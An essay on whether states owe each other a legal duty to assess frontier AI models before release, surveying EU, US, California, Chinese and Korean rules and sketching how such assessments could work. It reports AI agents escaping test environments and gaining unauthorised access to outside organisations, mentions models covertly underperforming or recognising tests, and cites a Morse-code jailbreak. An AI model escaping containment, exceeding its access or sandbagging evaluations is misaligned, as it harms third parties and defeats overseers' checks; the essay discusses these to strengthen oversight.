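The Court's decisions on assessment all concern the environment. As the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog notes, every judgment the Court has given on the rule of preventing harm arose from a dispute over cross-border environmental effects. This does not prove that the rule is limited to environmental harm, because a court can only decide the cases that states bring. But the Court based the duty to assess partly on the wide acceptance of environmental assessments, and governments' studies of dams and factories are not evidence that they feel bound to study software. Supporters of extending the duty to AI models therefore have to rely on due diligence alone.

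A second objection is that a criminal who misuses a model breaks the causal chain. The UK Supreme Court could treat emissions from burning the Horse Hill oil as an effect of extracting it because everyone agreed that someone would burn it, but nobody can be sure that a particular model will be misused. *Corfu Channel* partly answers this objection, because the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible without establishing who had laid the mines. But Albania must have known about a particular minefield and failed to warn the ships, whereas the company's government would know only that some unidentified user might do harm. The case for a breach would be much stronger if the government had seen test results or learned of earlier attacks.

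The objection also holds only if damage requires a person to misuse the model. Porcaro, in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, writes that large models used for routine office work "occasionally end up hacking infrastructure". If an agent does this without a user's instruction, there is no criminal user between the company and the damage, and the case looks more like an industrial accident.

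Opponents can also say that nobody knows the probabilities. Estimates of the chance that a model helps cause an epidemic might differ a thousandfold, and a government cannot ban every product that somebody fears. This is a good reason to be cautious about bans, but uncertainty about a serious danger is usually a reason to study it. The difficulty is deciding how much evidence should trigger a study. If speculation were enough, every new program would need one. The seabed chamber's standard of "plausible indications" is more workable, and a short screening could distinguish a spelling checker from a model that performs well on virology tests.

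The objection that few states recognise such a duty is harder to answer. States have debated due diligence for years in the related field of cyber operations. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that they have agreed on a voluntary norm but still disagree about whether the law binds them. A 2021 report by government experts said that the norm does not require a state to monitor all digital activity on its territory. If states have not agreed that the law requires them to stop attacks they know about, one cannot presume that they have accepted a duty to test models that might help with future attacks.

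Due diligence can apply to a technology without a separate body of state practice on it, but states' views still affect what counts as reasonable care. A court would be more willing to condemn a government for leaving a model untested if other governments regarded testing as a legal obligation. The Partnership on AI's members rightly say only that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents.

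### Existing law and current proposals

States already have a legal duty to assess a data centre's significant cross-border environmental effects. They also have a general duty not to knowingly let their territory be used to violate other states' rights, even if the attacker uses AI. A duty to have models assessed before release is still a proposal, although lawyers can argue for it from existing rules where physical harm is at stake.

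The International Law Commission may clarify whether the duty applies. In 2025 it took up due diligence in international law as a general topic and put Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, in charge. Announcing a lecture on the subject, Ridings asked whether the Court had "opened the door" to a general customary duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states. If the answer is yes, the case for applying the duty to AI models would be considerably stronger, but the Commission has received only her first report so far, in 2026. Its work would not bind states by itself, and governments may respond slowly. The UN General Assembly only "took note" of the 2001 articles on prevention, according to the United Nations.

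Others want new law. ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation that works on technology and peace, proposes a narrow binding agreement on extreme cross-border risks, including loss of control over advanced AI and its misuse for biological or cyber attacks. The agreement would apply only to systems above a threshold of computing power and capability. Similarly, after the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on shared standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system.

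Until states agree on something like this, a government's legal position depends largely on what it knows. If a company's tests show that a model can help make a virus, and the government sees the results but still allows an unrestricted release, another state would have a serious argument that the government failed to exercise due diligence. The argument is weaker if nobody has tested the model, which could tempt a government not to ask for tests. The Court's 2025 statement that states must actively seek scientific information would remove that temptation if it applied to AI, but the Court was addressing climate change.

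## Do states already require AI models to be tested before release?

Several governments now require developers to examine powerful AI models for dangers, but these laws are not yet evidence that states accept a customary duty to each other. The European Union has the most extensive requirements. China checks public AI services mainly for forbidden content, and California makes the largest developers publish their own safety rules and follow them. The US federal government relies on voluntary testing, although in June 2026 it forced a company to withdraw two models.

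### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate other models, and it explains in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in that decision.

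Under Article 55 of the Act, the developer must test the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article sets no date for the tests, but the Act's preamble indicates that developers should run them particularly before the first release. The duties continue after release because they also cover risks from the model's use.

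The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 with details on how to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories must always consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, loss of human control, and large-scale manipulation of people. They must report on the model to the Commission's AI Office by the time they release it and keep monitoring it once it is in use. They usually also have to bring in outside evaluators.

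The choice of dangers was disputed. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), legislators who had negotiated the Act complained that a draft of the code made it "entirely voluntary" to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final code requires signatories to consider these risks when they look for further dangers, but does not include them among the four dangers.

The Commission does not approve models in advance, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can set this process in motion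 by alerting the Commission to a risky model, which requires a simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

### The agents that got out of their tests

The Commission's first inquiries under these powers concern damage that AI agents did during testing. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In another incident, an Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

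Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, which became public in October. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. In early December the Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

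The companies may have a defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, and some lawyers think it does not.

But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 offers some support for this view, because it requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though its drafters probably had deliberate trials in mind, not an agent that escaped by accident. Either developer would find the exemption harder to invoke if its model was already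 on sale in the EU when the incident happened.

The dispute shows that AI models, unlike most projects that need an environmental assessment, can cause harm before the assessment is finished. A tannery releases no chromium until it opens, so a study completed just before the opening can still protect the river. But an AI agent can damage a computer system abroad while its developer is testing whether it is safe, so a law that required only a finished evaluation before release would not have protected Hugging Face.

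### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses "catastrophic" risks, in which a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime largely on its own, or escaping its developer's control.

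The developer decides how to test for these risks. It must publish a framework that explains its methods, and it must follow that framework. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. California largely lets each company decide what an AI assessment contains, much as *Pulp Mills* largely let each state decide what an environmental assessment contains. A company that promised little could therefore comply easily, although customers and journalists could compare its framework with those of its competitors.

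SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from such use. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But the definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, so an agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not count. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

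New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counts three state laws on frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced models, and warns that Congress could override these laws. The draft Great American AI Act would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft offers only a voluntary federal programme for testing models.

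### China and South Korea

China was the first to adopt binding rules. Under its Interim Measures of August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, reviews the company's assessment and often also tests the service. After launch, the company must stop any illegal output, correct the model and report what happened.

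The accompanying technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that violates "core socialist values". Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. In another test, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. Such thresholds work better for offensive language than for help with weapons, because a person trying to make a virus may need only one good answer.

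The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes the result as a government veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what those products may say. The institute opposes licensing, but its description seems fair for services offered to the public, which a company cannot lawfully launch before completing the process.

South Korea's approach is closer to the European one. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to send the results to the science ministry.

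### Voluntary testing in the United States

No US federal statute requires developers to test their models before release. President Trump instead set up a voluntary arrangement in an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

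The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at virology would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out other possible gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks.

Federal officials also test models under agreements with companies. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to similar ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the new agreements allow evaluation both before and after release. Developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so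 testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

The government soon went beyond voluntary testing. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. They returned on 1 July (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that a broad launch followed only after the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" in July.

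Adam Conner, who wrote both of those analyses, is a vice president of the Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration. But the technology writer Timothy B. Lee had already reached the same conclusion in June, in Lee (2026), *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. An analysis in Just Security, however, argued that the order could not lawfully have created a permit requirement without authority from Congress, and that courts would block any attempt to impose one. Both views can be right, because a developer that has watched the government remove a competitor's models has good reason to cooperate even if no law requires it to ask for permission.

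Outsiders cannot judge how good the federal review is. The administration finished its framework in early August, but Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it and that only companies considering taking part would see the details. A second Fortune (2026) article reported that five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable approach".

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made further promises in an accord they signed with the White House in September. They agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by 31 December 2026, and to set minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. These pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

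### The bills before Congress

Congress could replace this arrangement with legislation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations for checks. Under the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Testing before internal deployment would address the problem of agents that escape before release. The draft would also make developers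 liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the other two bills have none. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. For now, the bills are evidence of what some legislators want, but not of settled American practice.

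### Is a custom forming?

The EU's 27 members, China and South Korea make up 29 of the UN's 193 members, and the EU members share a single law, so this is far from a general practice. The position of the United States matters more than the count, because the practice behind a customary rule should include the states most involved, and American companies make many of the most capable models. California's law is American practice, since the conduct of regional authorities counts as their country's conduct. But the International Law Commission gives less weight to a state's practice when it is inconsistent, and the US federal government's official position is that testing is voluntary.

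American policy has also changed too quickly to look settled. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Less than 18 months later, the Trump administration was deciding when a company could release its model.

The laws differ on what a developer has to test for. An EU evaluation must cover weapons and loss of control, a Chinese one concentrates on what a chatbot says, and the federal benchmark measures hacking. Some variation would not prevent a customary duty from forming, because national environmental laws were also more alike in procedure than in content when the International Court of Justice found such a duty in *Pulp Mills*. But those laws all concerned harm to the environment. Screening chatbots for political content does not show that a government accepts a duty to find out whether they could help cause an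 epidemic.

There is even less evidence that governments test models because they believe international law requires it. The EU adopted its AI Act mainly under its power to regulate its internal market, and the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents under EU law. A protest that the United States had broken international law by failing to supervise the two companies would have been much better evidence of a customary duty. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI provides for risk and impact assessments, but a party that carries them out is meeting a treaty obligation, which doesn't show that it believes custom requires them.

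Most of these rules also differ from the customary environmental duty in whom they protect. That duty requires a state to protect people in other states from activities on its own territory. The AI Act works more like a product safety law, which protects buyers from dangerous goods wherever they are made. It defines systemic risk by impact on the EU market, and its duties apply to models placed on that market, so a company in Paris that offered a powerful model only in Africa would appear to escape them. China's measures likewise exempt companies that do not offer their services to the public in China.

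The United States imposed its export controls to protect its own national security, not to benefit foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026) described the June action as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Keeping a capable hacking model from users abroad might still prevent some attacks on their neighbours. But the government's framework could make it harder for other countries to protect themselves if it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which Conner lists as an open question. The secrecy is also a legal problem, because other states cannot accept or copy a practice they cannot see.

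California comes closest to the customary duty because several leading developers have their headquarters there and its law treats a risk of 50 deaths as catastrophic wherever they would occur. But the law gives foreign governments no right to be told about a risk before a model's release or to discuss how to reduce it.

A supporter of a customary duty could answer that early environmental laws were also written for the home public. The United States did not pass its 1969 statute to protect Canadian or Mexican rivers, yet in 2010 the Court treated the spread of such laws as support for a duty to neighbours. The Court did reason loosely, but by 2010 states had also endorsed assessment in the Rio Declaration, promised it in treaties on the sea and on cross-border harm, and argued in court about it as a duty they owed each other. Uruguay accepted that it had to assess its pulp mill, while no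 government has made a comparable concession about an AI model.

The Court recognised the environmental duty 41 years after the American statute and 18 years after states worldwide had endorsed assessment at Rio. The practice of assessing AI models is three years old, counting from China's 2023 rules. If recognition again took 41 years, a court would recognise a duty to assess AI models in 2064.

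Custom has no minimum period, and a duty to test AI models could form faster than the duty to assess environmental impact did. A developer can release a model in a hundred countries on the same day, so many governments face the same risk at once, whereas a dam affects one river. The EU's law already applies to every major developer that sells there, wherever it is based. But companies that follow European rules worldwide do not create custom unless governments also change what they require.

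Existing laws could influence a legal dispute long before then, as evidence of what a careful government can do. The *South China Sea* tribunal checked China's environmental reports against China's own assessment law. A court could likewise ask why a government that tests models to protect its own public had ignored similar dangers to people abroad. The United States would also struggle to argue that it cannot stop a dangerous release, since it had two models withdrawn in June 2026.

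## What would a duty to assess AI models have to require?

A duty to assess AI models could follow the stages of an environmental assessment, from screening to follow-up. The rules on timing and notification would need the most change, because a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, and the harm could occur in almost any country. In the earlier example, a company's engineers suspect that its new model could help a small group make a virus or hack into a foreign waterworks. The company's government would first have to decide whether the model needs an assessment.

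### Which models need an assessment

In 2015 the International Court of Justice inferred the risk of Costa Rica's road from facts available before construction, such as its length and its distance from the river. The closest equivalent for an AI model is the amount of computation used to train it. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

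According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), developers can estimate how much compute a model's training will use before the model exists, and the companies that run data centres may be able to check the amount. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests for dangerous abilities miss failures nobody has thought of, whereas a compute threshold applies whatever the danger turns out to be.

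But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss them (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). His co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on that threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, and that Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

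In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He may be right, but the threshold would still have to fall over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored computer clusters and models below the threshold remain harmless. If the computing needed to reach the same ability fell to a third of its level each year, a dangerous model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years.

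Proposals for international agreements differ widely on how much computing power should trigger restrictions. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which give specific thresholds. One would start licensing or monitoring at 10²² operations and two at 10²⁵, while the thresholds for banning training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds don't count the computing power a model uses after training, even though a model that spends longer on each answer can do harder tasks. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

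A capability trigger would measure the danger more directly. If the company's model performed well on virology tests, it would need a full assessment even if little computing had gone into it. But someone would have to test the model to find out whether it needed a full assessment, which is the same circularity that UN Environment found in environmental screening.

Governments could also list activities that always need an assessment, as the Espoo Convention does for refineries and large dams. An AI list might include training a model on the genomes of dangerous viruses, giving an agent unsupervised access to the internet, and publishing the weights of a powerful model. The list would cover a small specialised biology model that any compute threshold would miss. But it would soon be out of date, a problem with lists of activities that the International Law Commission recognised in 2001.

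*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) avoids fixed figures by defining frontier AI as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This definition keeps up with the technology, but it could exempt a model from scrutiny merely because its competitors had improved, even though the model would be just as useful to someone making a virus as it was the year before.

The best design probably combines these triggers. Computing power above a low threshold, or a listed activity, would trigger a short screening to determine whether the model needs a full assessment. The California report supports using compute as an easy first filter. The high seas agreement similarly has a low threshold for screening and a higher one for a full study.

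### When the project begins

An assessment has to come before the project begins, but for an AI model the project could begin with training, use inside the company, or release to the public.

Before training, a company has no model to test, but it can estimate the computing power training will use, decide which data to leave out, and plan how to secure the weights and isolate the test computers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that a compute threshold can prompt a risk assessment before a training run starts. Agents escaped from their tests in the summer of 2026, which shows why assessment before training matters.

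Use inside the company comes next, and it may involve the most capable models. In July 2026, Anthropic had not released its strongest model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers that model and describes a review that takes place before a model is deployed internally. But a company's own policies may leave it free to change such a review. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company's separate framework for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

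Releasing a model gives access to people who want to misuse it, and once the company has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies. In the river cases, a court could in principle have ordered a state to dismantle a mill or a road. But a government that allows a company to publish weights without an assessment cannot fix the mistake by doing one later.

Alan Boyle's suggestion that a complex project may need several assessments suits AI well. A company could submit a plan before training, test the model before its staff use it widely, and complete the study before release. Publishing the weights later would require a further decision, even if the model had been on the company's servers for a year without trouble.

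### Baseline, alternatives and safeguards

Much of the UN Environment Programme's list of minimum contents for an impact assessment carries over to AI. For a model, the baseline is what people could do without it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an experiment in which novices simulate the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference in their success rates is an estimate of how much the model helps.

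Suppose 10 of 100 novices succeed with only the internet, and 25 of 100 succeed when they also have the company's model. The model adds 15 percentage points. If the comparison group can also use last year's models, and 22 succeed, the new model seems to add only 3 points. Every developer could use the second comparison to call its own contribution small, as with the mill's phosphorus. The study should therefore report both comparisons. The Court's 2025 requirement to consider cumulative effects supports this, if it extends to AI.

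The alternatives include a smaller model, a model trained without the virology data, access for approved users only, and no release. A useful comparison would estimate how much each option reduces both the risk and the benefits, because a model without virology data might also be worse at helping doctors.

Mitigation includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests, blocking suspicious users and running classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Evaluators should test the model with and without these safeguards. Otherwise they can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or a safeguard is blocking it. Safeguards can fail, and Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

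A study must also state what remains unknown. In the limitations section of its own report, Anthropic accepts that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, that abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Such admissions help a government only if they affect its decision, for example by leading it to require a wider safety margin.

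### How hard to push the model in a test

Test results depend heavily on capability elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that models that fail without tools often succeed when evaluators set them up better.

Suppose evaluators give the company's model 100 hazardous tasks, and the government requires strict safeguards for any model that completes at least 50 per cent. The model completes 20 per cent in its default form, and 60 per cent with specialist software and a few weeks of further training. A report that gave only the default score would be accurate, but the government would then not require the safeguards. Sampling the tannery's river only in the rainy season would mislead officials in the same way.

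Due diligence would require the government to ask what a determined attacker could do. If the company publishes the weights, an attacker can do the further training, so the score of 60 per cent matters. If the company keeps the weights on its servers, an outsider may be able to add tools but not retrain the model, so the evaluators would need another test with tools alone. Even if that score were only 40 per cent, the study would have to consider how well the company protects the weights, because a thief could retrain the model.

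An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of four attempts works is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent. But if the model fails at the same tasks every time, further attempts make no difference. Evaluators can find out which is the case by repeating each task.

The number of tasks also affects how precise a score is. A score of 60 per cent on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the model's true success rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. With only 20 tasks, the margin is about 21 points, and a model whose true success rate is well below the threshold could get the same score.

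Developers do not always explain why their elicitation is strong enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one safety framework half marks on this point because it listed suitable methods, including further training and tool use, but did not show that these would match the efforts of a real attacker. Models may also covertly underperform, so evaluators should look for signs of this before trusting a low score.

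### Who reviews the study

Few people outside the AI companies have both the skill and the access to review a developer's study. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is the best recent example.

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). In that section of its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, was low as of July. It reasoned that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment was unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and security would probably limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment.

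The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

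A government could breach an obligation of conduct by relying on an inadequate study, even if the study's conclusion was right. The reviewers' main reason for thinking the risk low would no longer apply to a more capable model, so a careful government that received this review would ask for better evidence before the company deployed one.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

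METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the use of AI to speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody can settle that kind of disagreement if the company alone decides whether it has crossed a threshold.

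Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses the social ties, and its criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that they do not determine its conclusions. The objection about authority is hard to answer, because an evaluator that depends on a company's permission may lose its access just when its findings become unwelcome.

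A legal duty could give evaluators a right of access and let a government or an international body choose them. It could also adapt the duplicate sampling used on the River Uruguay by having two teams separately test the same version of a model, so that a government that distrusted one team's methods could compare its result with the other's.

### What should prompt a new assessment

Some evidence about a model becomes available only after release. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Monitoring therefore has to test the conclusions of the pre-release assessment as well as enforce its conditions.

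A developer can also change a model long after assessing it, and further training is the clearest reason to assess it again. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical results from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. A regulator that looked only at the first stage would have seen almost no change.

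New tools, more time to work on each task, weaker safeguards and access for many more users could also raise the risk. So could events outside the company, such as a new way to get round a model's refusals or an attack in which someone used the model. A failed safeguard should count too, because the approval may have depended on it.

Small changes can add up. Suppose the company's model scores 30 per cent on the hazardous tasks when the government approves it, and each update adds 4 points. No single update looks important, but after five the model reaches the threshold of 50 per cent. The government should therefore compare each version with the one it originally assessed, as a careful government would with repeated expansions of a pulp mill.

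A company can watch for suspicious use of a model on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, it would have to rely on reports from researchers, security firms and victims. Those reports will be incomplete and the company will have little power to act on them, which is another reason to require a more demanding study before publication.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing some figures continuously, including how much AI research AI itself performs and how well people oversee the actions of AI agents. These figures could reveal changes in risk between assessments. They do not show whether a particular model can help someone make a virus, so they could supplement tests of that model but not replace them.

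### Whom to notify

Each river case involved one obvious neighbour, but the company's model could affect almost any state. Consulting the other 192 members of the United Nations one at a time, for a day each, would take more than six months.

A more practical method is to work through an international organisation, as the law of the sea does. The government could publish a summary of the risks and safeguards and give the technical details to the organisation in confidence. Any state could send the organisation questions or information before the release. The organisation could make recommendations, but under the existing approach to assessment it could not veto the release.

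States that face a particular danger would still need individual notice. If tests show that the model can break into a controller used by waterworks in three countries, those countries need time to fix the controller before the model is released. If an agent escapes during a test and enters computers abroad, the government should warn the state concerned at once, without waiting for a finished study. *Corfu Channel*, where Albania failed to warn the ships, supports this part of the duty most directly.

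A warning can be dangerous, because a state that learns how its own waterworks could be attacked also learns how to attack another state's. The warning could often explain what to repair without describing the full attack. It should also come early enough for the other state to contribute to the assessment, since its officials may be the only people who know that half its waterworks still use the old controller.

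### Cost and delay

Developers object that assessments would delay useful products and favour large companies that can afford them. Delay would also postpone safety benefits, since a model that can find flaws in a waterworks can help its owner fix them. In 2025 supporters of compute thresholds could reply that only a few companies would train models above the threshold, once or twice a year. A threshold low enough to catch the efficient models of 2026 would cover many more companies.

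Screening would reduce the burden. Suppose 200 models a year cross the lower threshold, a screening takes 2 working days and a full assessment takes 60. If only 10 models need a full assessment, the total is 1,000 working days, compared with 12,000 if every model needed one. A company can also do much of the work during training rather than waiting until the model is ready to sell.

Speed limits what an assessment can establish, however. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before deployment, using five tasks and ten business days of access to the model. It did not try to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold. A government that wanted to verify compliance might have to allow more time.

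### Secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some results private. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for bringing out dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. Companies also want to protect commercial secrets. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster.

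Environmental law already partly addresses confidentiality. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles let a state withhold industrial secrets and data vital to its national security, but the state must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can. METR did something similar by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers could then see where they had to trust the evaluators, though they still could not check the withheld evidence. A duty that allowed redactions would therefore have to require a reviewer with access to the full study, and the company should not be able to choose that reviewer on its own.

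### Tests that cannot rule out danger

A more serious objection is that the tests are not good enough. The Singapore statement says that current tests cannot yet show that a model lacks a given harmful ability. In one of its examples, researchers discovered only after a system's release that it would explain how to build bombs if someone asked in Morse code. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

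Defenders of assessment can reply that environmental predictions are often inaccurate too, and that due diligence requires a competent effort, not certainty. An imperfect test can reveal a danger but is much less able to show that none exists, so the law should treat the two results differently. If the company's model succeeds at a hazardous task, the government knows the model can do it, but a failure shows only that these evaluators did not get it to succeed with the time and tools they had.

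An inconclusive study should therefore not count as a pass. The government could permit limited access while evaluators build harder tests, and forbid publication of the weights until the tests are ready. This would frustrate developers whose models are harmless, but they could shorten the wait by helping to build the tests, and limited access would let them sell the model in the meantime.

### Weak national standards

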